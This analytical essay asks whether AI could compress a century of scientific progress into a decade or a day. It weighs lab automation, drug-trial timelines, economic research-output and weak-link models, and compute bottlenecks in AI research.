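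In 2020 a robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 experiments in eight days while searching for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that it worked about 40 times faster than a person, who would need half a working day for each experiment. The robot ran 16 samples at a time in 43 rounds of about four and a half hours, so each round took about as long as a person needs for one experiment. Nearly all of the gain came from running samples in batches and working 24 hours a day instead of eight.

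Running experiments in parallel speeds up a search through many independent mixtures, but it helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. More recent laboratories have mostly increased the number of experiments they run at once. In February 2026 OpenAI and the American company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an AI model had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and had cut the cost of production by 40 per cent. The tests ran in six rounds of about 6,000 mixtures each.

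Some designs also collect data faster. At North Carolina State University in 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group continuously changed the conditions while chemicals flowed through a thin tube, and measured the product every half second. Earlier systems waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it once. The group reported collecting at least ten times as much data in the same time.

Much of this speed disappears over whole projects. According to figures that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected, one commercial laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers claims to produce publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, about 90 times faster. Its customers' time to publication fell only from almost two years to one. In another project, an automated system for engineering proteins took six months, including shipping delays, to do work that had taken people six to twelve months.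 Its developers thought that continuous operation could reduce the system's time to one or two weeks.

DeBardeleben expects such laboratories to be most useful where people can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments. They help less with fieldwork, unique observations and experiments at large facilities. He also recommends keeping records of failed experiments so that later systems don't repeat them. Published papers seldom include failures, so they give the software misleading information about what works.

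The best-known disputed result comes from the Berkeley laboratory, whose software critics think mistook known compounds for new ones. Misidentifying products is especially harmful in an automated loop, because the software uses the wrong answer to choose what to make next. In 2024 a doctoral student at MIT reported, in a widely quoted result, that scientists at a large company had discovered 44 per cent more materials with the help of AI. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data, so the figure does not count as evidence.

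### How many experiments a better reasoner needs

Automation makes experiments quicker to run. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that better thinking would also make many of them unnecessary, and they list several ways a good enough reasoner could use thought instead.

Sometimes old data already contain the answer. If they don't, a better reasoner may find a quicker test that is equally reliable, or combine many quick but unreliable ones. It might investigate several questions in one experiment and interpret results too complicated for people to understand. It might order one bacterium that makes ten drugs instead of ordering all ten from a laboratory. It could also skip the test and build a device that works whichever answer is correct. Engineers did this with an early GPS satellite, whose clock could run with or without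 a correction for relativity.

People already run fewer experiments when experiments are expensive. Programmers try things out all the time because they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. Space probe engineers can't repair much after launch, so they think far longer before committing to a design. The comparison supports Yudkowsky and Soares up to a point, but space engineers also test their hardware on the ground for years. In 2018, after two decades of careful design, screws and washers came loose from the James Webb Space Telescope during such tests.

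Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. This shows how much people can gain by working on the slowest step. But someone had to develop and build that equipment first, which is one reason the earlier years produced so little of the map.

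Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss general relativity, which astronomers first tested on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, when they measured how far the Sun's gravity bent starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the eight-year wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. The eight years are counted from 1911, when Einstein had only an early version of the theory and published a prediction of half the correct bending. He believed that value until 1915, when he found the right one by improving the theory, without any measurement of starlight. His correction shows that reasoning can fix a mistake before an experiment exposes it, but the four years it took show that even a great reasoner can go on believing a wrong result.

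Building might go faster too. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI could use living cells to manufacture things. Some algae are a micrometre wide and double in less than a day, and the ribosomes in every cell assemble proteins from genetic instructions. A cell of that size weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so growing a tonne from one cell would take 60 doublings, or up to two months at one doubling a day. Two months is very fast for a new industry but far too slow to fit a century of development into a day.

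### The case for slow tests

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, takes the opposite view in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He argues that reasoning produces only hypotheses, which experiments have to turn into knowledge. Archimedes may have been as clever as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebra, precise observations of the planets and the nineteenth-century experiments with light. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but experimenters did not detect it until 2012.

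Luuk also built a simulation in which an agent searches for discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. Let r be the share of available hypotheses that would lead to progress, and let β measure the agent's intelligence. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking a productive one is

π = β + (1 − β)r

A smarter agent's advantage is the ratio of its π to the less intelligent agent's. Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If half of all hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing works well enough. If one in a hundred is productive, it makes progress 8.3 times as fast. With these values of β, the advantage can't exceed 9 (0.9/0.1), however hard the problem is.

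Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. Luuk also added steps that required slow authorisation. In the version with quick tests, these steps reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 to 2.8. Both agents had to wait for authorisation, but the wait made up a larger share of the faster agent's total time.

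The limit of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose. If ordinary scientists had a β of 0.001, the limit would be 900. Nobody has measured the actual value of β. His simulation also assumes that every test takes equally long for every agent and that agents can't run tests in parallel. These assumptions exclude most of the savings that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems. His stronger point, that tests run in sequence set a minimum time, doesn't depend on the simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point but expect fewer and shorter tests.

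In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens outside the laboratory. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from the slow process by which people adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around electric motors. A car drove itself across the Mojave Desert in a 2005 contest, but no company offered the general public rides without anyone at the wheel until 2020.

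Slow adoption can indirectly slow development, even if "development" means only verified designs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that products improve through use, because some failures appear only on real roads or in real hospitals. When those failures could kill people, developers have to expand use cautiously, so they learn slowly. This applies more to new aircraft and medicines than to new alloys or mathematical methods.

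They also published an essay in July 2025 on how AI might slow science. In the forum discussion *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a commenter objected that the essay was about AI similar to the language models available then, whereas people who predict a century of progress in a decade have very different future systems in mind. Evidence about current tools can't settle what those systems could do, but testing their designs would still take time.

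### A new drug with instant thinking

A new drug for a chronic disease shows how much of the delay each side can explain. According to LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), discovery typically takes only the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more. The table gives rough estimates of the time that would remain if all thinking took no time and the first candidate to enter trials succeeded. The first set of estimates assumes present rules, and the second includes only delays that come from the drug or the patients.

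| Step | Present rules (months) | Shortest sequence (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of making and testing molecules | 2 | 1 |
| Making a supply and testing its safety in animals | 4 | 1 |
| Regulator's wait before the first human dose | 1 | 0 |
| Small trial to find a safe dose | 6 | 1 |
| Medium-sized trial of whether it works | 6 | 0 |
| Large trial with a year of treatment | 18 | 12 |
| Regulator's review | 12 | 0 |
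| **Total** | **49** | **15** |

The year of treatment is based on international guidelines, under which at least 100 patients should normally take such a drug for a year. The second column assumes that enough volunteers are ready on the first day and that the large trial also serves as the medium-sized one.

Under current rules, instant thinking shortens ten years to about four, a speed-up of 2.4. If artificial reviewers also read the application instantly, 37 months would remain. Reaching 15 months would require people to change the rules and accept more risk, since patients would start a year of treatment after only a few weeks of animal tests. This supports Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, which argues that institutions hold up progress more often than a lack of intelligence does. But institutional reform can't shorten 12 of the 15 months, which are spent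 waiting to see what a year of treatment does.

The COVID-19 vaccines come close to a real test of this calculation. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days. The US regulator authorised it for emergency use 11 months later. By then, manufacturers had already made millions of doses, and researchers had overlapped the trials as far as they thought safe. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days. The quick design relied on many years of earlier laboratory work on related viruses and on vaccines of the same type.

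Faster discovery has made less difference so far where clinical trials still run at the ordinary pace. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, that the AI-driven company Insilico Medicine took from discovery to a candidate for safety testing in 18 months, a stage that normally takes at least five or six years. The company chose the candidate in early 2021. Researchers published the results of a 12-week placebo-controlled trial with 71 patients in June 2025, more than four years later.

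The calculation already includes better choice of candidates, the main benefit that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so avoiding those failures would save a great deal of money and effort. It would also save time where researchers must learn from one failure before trying again. But each drug would still take at least 15 months to get through the sequence.

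A shorter sequence would need a quick test that could stand in for the year of treatment. Such tests sometimes exist. Regulators approve HIV drugs partly on how far they reduce the amount of virus in the blood, which doctors can measure within weeks. But these substitutes can fail badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the drugs more than doubled the death rate. A better reasoner might have predicted this, but nobody could have been sure without the trial.

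### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics and asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. An air force gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes. He names five things that could limit progress when intelligence is plentiful:

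1. The outside world has its own speed, including the speed of cells, animals and machines.
2. Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
3. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent mind can't predict them well.
4. Laws, habits and the need for people's consent restrict what anyone may do.
5. Physical laws set limits that nothing can overcome.

Amodei thinks that intelligence will eventually overcome many of these limits, though not physical law. He predicts that with AI, biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, about ten times as fast as biologists would otherwise manage. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and redesign some equipment a certain number of times, and each attempt takes time. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in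 five to ten years, because so much work could happen in parallel.

The drug calculation helps explain this apparently odd combination. A decade has room for eight 15-month sequences one after another, with any number of other drugs in trials at the same time, but a year doesn't have room for even one sequence. Amodei assumes roughly a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well, and he blames slow trials largely on drugs whose benefits are small or uncertain. Statistics support him, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. That makes recruitment faster, but patients still have to take the drug for as long as before.

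His estimate therefore depends on how many times researchers have to learn from one human trial before they can design the next. A century of medicine could fit into a decade if it contains five to eight such steps, but thirty would take more than 37 years even with the shortest sequence in the table. Nobody knows the number, and it probably varies widely between diseases. Treatments for ageing could be particularly slow, because researchers may have to wait ten years for side effects to appear in people.

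Amodei's second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is mainly about the dangers of AI. He again describes AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed but may have to wait for the physical world. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

Some readers think Amodei expects too little. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that he imagines AI as talented people running 100 times faster and gives no reason why progress should stop there. Much smarter systems might save significant time by needing fewer trials or finding better substitutes for them, but extra speed alone would add little. In the drug example, instant thinking removes 71 of the original 120 months. Thinking 100 times faster than a human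 already shrinks those 71 months to about three weeks, so going even faster could save at most three more weeks.

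## Diminishing returns and slow tasks in economic models

The drug example follows one project from start to finish. Economists usually relate all the research in an economy to how fast its technology improves. In their models, an enormous increase in thinking might bring much less progress than expected, both because research has diminishing returns and because slow tasks hold back fast ones.

### The research equation

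The standard equation for research output is

dA/dt = d × Rᵃ × Aᵇ

A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. dA/dt is how fast A rises, R is research effort, and d is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are to begin with. The Stanford economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. Ord (2026) writes it with different letters and explains the two exponents in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

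The exponent a describes how research output changes when more researchers work at the same time. If a is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If a is below 1, they produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate some of one another's work and need more coordination. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If a is 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast, and if a is 0.5, only ten times as fast.

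The exponent b describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If b is 1, a fixed number of researchers can improve technology by the same percentage every year indefinitely. If b is below 1, the percentage falls as technology advances because researchers find the easy ideas first, which is called the "fishing out" effect. If b is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help researchers make later ones, but not enough to keep the percentage constant. If b is below 0, the absolute size of the yearly improvement also shrinks as technology advances.

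For technology to keep growing at a steady rate, research effort has to grow too:

growth rate of A = a × growth rate of R / (1 − b)

So when b is below 1, having a million times as many researchers speeds up progress at first, but the speedup fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

Solomonoff's 1985 equation for the price of computing is the special case in which a and b are both 1, so it leaves out both kinds of diminishing returns.

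### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared how fast various technologies improved with how many researchers worked on them. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip makers kept up that pace for decades, but they eventually needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the percentage improvement per researcher fell by a factor of more than 18. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that, across the whole economy, research effort rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed about the same.

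These figures imply very different values of b. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, each doubling required about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. That makes b about 0.8 if a is 1. For the economy as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse take a to be 0.75 and use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that makes b −1.4. With these values, maintaining the same rate of progress takes about nine times as many researchers after each doubling of total factor productivity.

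Much of the difference comes from the choice of units, since doubling the density of a chip doesn't double what an economy can produce. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also questions why anyone should expect a constant percentage improvement. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense as they were at first, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first one did. If it takes 25 times as many researchers, each of them adds over a million times as much as their early predecessors did. The objection is fair as a criticism of the word "harder". But if a century of progress means a hundred more years of improvement at the usual percentage rate, it still requires the additional researchers.

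Later studies partly support the finding. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, who applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found that research productivity was falling there too. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied American firms over four decades and found that patents per unit of research spending were rising. Firms with more patents still grew faster, but the growth that patents didn't account for had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

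Patents are a poor measure of ideas, because firms can file more of them without having better ideas. But if Fort and colleagues are right, the consequences depend on whether "development" means designs or products. Artificial researchers could produce verified designs with less fishing out than Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest, but products based on those designs would face an obstacle that more research doesn't remove.

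Diminishing returns also don't rule out explosive growth if the technology itself supplies the researchers. Suppose that research effort is a fixed stock of computing hardware, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, and that A measures that efficiency. Ord substitutes C × A for R, which gives

dA/dt = d × Cᵃ × Aᵃ⁺ᵇ

If a + b is greater than 1, this equation goes to infinity at a finite date, just as Solomonoff's does. With the figures for chips, a + b would be about 1.8, so growth would still become infinite despite the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured. With the figures for the whole economy, a + b would be −0.65, and growth would fade. Ord points out that a fixed delay in each cycle of the loop would keep growth from becoming infinite at a finite date, as a factory delay would in Solomonoff's equation.

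### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress as what the economy would achieve in a century if research effort kept growing by 4 per cent a year. In their model, technology then improves by 1.25 per cent a year. They calculate in two steps that fitting this progress into a decade would take 600 times more research effort.

To make technology improve ten times faster, Rᵃ has to rise tenfold. If a is 0.75, R itself has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, because researchers are using up the easy ideas ten times as fast. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, making the total increase about 620-fold. If effort rises steadily instead of starting with a jump, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it has to double roughly every year, which comes to about 1,000-fold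 over the decade.

The 29 is a little low. Effort grows about 50-fold in an ordinary century at 4 per cent a year, and a compressed century has to produce the same ideas, so 21.5 times 50, or about 1,100, is more consistent. The difference hardly affects their conclusion, because they expect AI research effort to grow by far more than that once it matches the total effort of human researchers. They describe two scenarios for the following decade.

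| | Conservative: growth per year | Conservative: total over ten years | Aggressive: growth per year | Aggressive: total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | none | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 10,000 times | 5 times | 10 million times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 1,000 times | 2.5 times | 10,000 times |
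| AI research effort | 5 times | 10 million times | 25 times | 100 trillion times |

Their text later gives ten billion for the conservative scenario, but the factors in the table multiply to ten million. They calculate that even this would bring more than 300 years of progress in ten years. Solving their equation in continuous time gives about 280 years.

The projection depends on how MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort. They count the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution, and assume that developers can turn more efficient training into a proportionally larger number of AI researchers. They also assume that ideas will get harder for AI to find at the same rate as they have for people. Some of these choices may be too cautious. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to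 a decline in researchers' average ability, since the most able people tend to go into research first. Copies of a program would all have the same ability, so the stepping-on-toes parameter, a, could be closer to 1 for AI. AI researchers could also train on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes, and be expert in many fields at once.

The biggest simplification is that research effort consists entirely of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two ways to correct this. In one, they combine thinking, C, with physical labour and equipment, P, to get

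R = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If P doesn't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking has to be almost four times larger than before, and thinking then has to grow 43 per cent faster. They allow for this by raising the required increase from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Applying the formula to the whole century gives about 22,000-fold, still far less than ten million.

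The other correction, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, is much more pessimistic. It assumes that researchers do the most divisible work first, so each additional researcher has less work that can be done without waiting for something. The rate of progress then rises with the logarithm of R. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this makes a century of progress in a decade much less certain. They still think it more likely than not, although its start could be delayed by a few years.

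### A century in a day

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that a century could fit into a day. The figures below are arithmetic, extending their equation to that case.

Technology has to improve 36,525 times faster than usual. The compressed century passes through the same levels of technology as the ordinary one, so Aᵇ is the same at each stage and the extra speed has to come from Rᵃ. R therefore has to be 36,525^(1/a) times its value at the same stage of an ordinary century. Effort would have grown 50-fold by the end of an ordinary century, and the compressed century needs that growth too.

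| Value of a | Increase needed for speed alone | Including the 50-fold growth of an ordinary century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,525 times | 1.8 million times |
| 0.75 | 1.2 million times | 61 million times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 billion times | 67 billion times |

The 50-fold growth assumes that effort grows 4 per cent a year. At the slower rate implied by the 20-fold figure for 1930 to 2020, effort would grow about 28-fold over the century, and the numbers in the last column would be a little over half as large.

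The middle row uses the value of a that MacAskill and Moorhouse chose. If Drexler's imaginary machines did all this thinking, they would need about 750 times the world's present electricity generation by the end of the day.

The aggressive scenario's 100-trillion-fold growth in research effort is far more than the bottom row requires, but it takes ten years, and AI researchers would be using up ideas throughout. In this model, each century of steady progress requires effort to grow 50-fold. At the aggressive scenario's rate of 25-fold a year, that takes about 15 months, so progress never gets faster than a century every 15 months. In the conservative scenario, the limit is a century every two and a half years. To do a century in a day, effort would have to grow 50-fold within that day, on top of an initial jump of 1.2 million times. Someone could arrange the jump by building an enormous number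 of artificial researchers and keeping them idle until the day began, but there is no obvious reason to do so.

With Trammell's logarithm, the required increase has more than 21,000 digits. The observable universe contains far fewer atoms than this number, so under this assumption no amount of computing power would be enough.

### Weak links

In models with weak links, an economy has to perform many tasks, and having plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. In a 2019 model of this kind, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, AI takes over a growing share of tasks, but the tasks that people still do can hold back growth. Growth can become explosive if machines take over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas.

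*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops this approach and compares it with American data since 1950. It treats a task as automated once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. The costs are equal at the moment of switching, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. The paper estimates that difference at three percentage points a year or more. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

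When a task becomes very cheap, its share of the economy often shrinks. Farming, the usual example, once employed a large share of the American workforce and now produces less than 1 per cent of national income. Computers have become vastly cheaper since 1985, but information technology's share of American output has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent. If computing could easily replace other things, people would have spent a much larger share of their money on it as its price fell. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, calculates that even an infinite amount of today's software would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer, because software accounts for about 2 per cent of its economy.

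This matters for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. They acknowledge in a footnote that one can't simply average the rates of progress in different fields, because a field that improves quickly may come to count for less. A thousandfold improvement in something people already have enough of may contribute little toward a century's worth of progress.

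### One case in numbers

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how well one input can replace another. Let T be the amount of thinking and E the number of experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. If they have equal weight, research output Y is

Y = [½ T^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents become −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/T + 1/E)

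Y starts at 1. If thinking increases tenfold and the number of experiments stays the same, Y rises to 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.82. If thinking increases a hundredfold, Y rises to 1.98. With infinitely many artificial researchers and the same number of experiments, 1/T falls to zero and Y reaches 2, so a civilisation would get exactly twice as much research done as at the start.

This is the same formula as Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up, applied to output instead of time.

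The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows the factor by which research output rises when the number of experiments stays fixed. When the elasticity is exactly 1, output is instead the square root of T × E.

| Elasticity | Thinking × 10 | Thinking × 100 | Thinking × 1 million | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
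| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling, which rises very steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. A tenfold increase in output requires an elasticity above about 0.77, and a 36,525-fold increase requires one above about 0.94. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but a 36,525-fold increase in output takes 1.3 billion times as much thinking.

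When the elasticity is above 1, enough thinking can replace experiments completely. With an elasticity of 2 and no experiments, output is still a quarter of T. At that elasticity, a 36,525-fold increase in output takes only about 145,000 times as much thinking. This is roughly the assumption behind the strongest version of the argument, in which computed results replace experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for physical inputs has an elasticity of exactly 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of them. With the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking raises total research effort only 3.3-fold. If a is 0.75, progress is then at most about 2.5 times faster than usual. Changing the elasticity alone therefore means that a century of progress takes at least 40 years instead of a decade, unless the physical inputs also grow faster than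 usual.

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution for research as a whole. Jones and Tonetti report an estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour in the American economy. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical reply to their work, gives the elasticity between tasks as 0.2. Neither figure measures how well thinking replaces experiments, and estimates for AI research, where computing power takes the place of experiments, disagree widely. Economists also estimate elasticities from fairly small changes in prices and quantities, and such estimates may be of little use for predicting the effects of a very large change. When an input becomes twice as abundant, people mostly go on working as before and use a bit more of it, but they may reorganise the work completely if it becomes a million times more abundant.

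### Automating or avoiding the slow tasks

The usual reply to weak-link models is that automation could speed up the slow tasks too. With an elasticity of 0.5, the most that output can multiply is 1 divided by the weight of the tasks that remain slow. If automation reduces that weight from a half to a tenth, the ceiling rises from 2 to 10, and at one hundredth it is 100. To raise output 36,525-fold, the weight has to fall below 0.0027 per cent, which is also the share of unaccelerated work that Amdahl's law allows when a century has to fit into a day.

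Jones and Tonetti reach a similar result when they simulate the future. New ideas speed up automation, which in turn speeds up the search for ideas, so growth accelerates for at least the next 50 years. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in about 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

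These dates are much less certain than they look, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks had become automated and when, a step they call a "heroic measurement". They also label their paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. But their central result, that the last few tasks matter far out of proportion to their number, doesn't depend on those dates, because it follows from the elasticity being well below 1.

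The speed of automation is one of the main points in dispute. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to whether people consider bottlenecks a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and questions the assumption that the set of tasks is fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the slowdown from tasks that are hard to automate. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow progress.

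People can also get rid of a slow task without automating it. Photographers used to wait for a laboratory to develop their film. Faster laboratories shortened the wait, but digital cameras removed the task altogether. In research, AlphaFold's predictions can let biologists avoid some slow measurements. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, so it can include a tractor replacing an ox as a better way to till the soil, but not an invention that makes tilling unnecessary. They chose this simplification partly because new tasks can also create new weak links.

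Researchers can do more of any slow task that remains. With unlimited thinking and an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in experiments raises output from 2 to 20. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to supply much of the additional physical work. They imagine a robot that costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. If the owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the number could double every six months.

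Raising experimental capacity 36,525-fold takes about 15 doublings, or seven and a half years at that pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that machines might eventually copy themselves much faster, since fruit flies can double their total weight in less than a week. At one doubling a week, the expansion would still take about 15 weeks. This delay doesn't rule out a century in a day, because builders could expand capacity before the compressed century began, as in Drexler's design-ahead. But they would have to build laboratories on an enormous scale first, and the extra laboratories wouldn't reduce serial time.

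Forecasts of economic growth show roughly how far apart the two sides are. At 2 per cent a year, incomes grow about sevenfold in a century, so fitting that century into a day would require the economy to grow sevenfold in a day. According to Bayesian Investor, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and at that rate a sevenfold increase takes 16 years. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then, which would cut the time to about seven and a half years or less. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's work that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term, even if its capabilities keep improving very quickly.

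## AI research as a test case

Research on AI avoids most of the delays that slow the development of new drugs and alloys, because its experiments are computer programs. A researcher changes how a model learns, trains a small version and measures how well it performs, without having to grow cells, recruit patients or build a prototype. The finished product is software that its developers can copy and use almost immediately. If simulated research can compress decades of progress in any field outside mathematics, it should be able to do so in AI.

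Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, add that researchers can often measure success in this field clearly, and that AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. AI research done by AI also improves the researchers, which creates the kind of feedback loop Good described. If this loop makes AI progress faster and faster while the hardware stays the same, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Better hardware would help too, but it depends on factories that take years to build.

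### Twenty million researchers and no new chips

Chan and colleagues estimate how many artificial researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a day's work, then

10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20,000,000

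so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. The central figure is about twice the number of human researchers in the world, whereas the leading AI companies employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would be as cheap to run as today's systems. It also includes no extra computing power for experiments. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million without buying more chips for experiments, each researcher would have one ten-thousandth as much computing power for them as before.

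Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power went on final training runs in 2024, and the other 90 per cent on training that didn't directly contribute to a public product. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is very fast for hardware but slow compared with how quickly a company could copy artificial researchers.

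More thinking might reduce the number of experiments AI research needs, as it might in biology. How much it can reduce them depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power (the elasticity of substitution between the two).

### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to prices. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies can easily replace people with computing, they should have shifted strongly towards computing as its price fell.

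Let K be the computing power a company uses for research, H its number of staff, w the wage and r the price of computing. The first model is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

The elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which means thinking and computing power can easily replace each other.

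Their second model counts experiments instead of computing power. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas on AI models nearly as large as the best ones, so experiments need more computing power as those models grow. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

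The models' results differ because the same purchases mean different things in each. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest AI models need a hundred times as much of it. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. If a company buys a hundred times as much computing, in the first model it is taking advantage of the lower price. In the second, it is paying ten times as much to run the same number of experiments, presumably because it can't do without them.

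| Data used | Elasticity, counting computing power | Elasticity, counting full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
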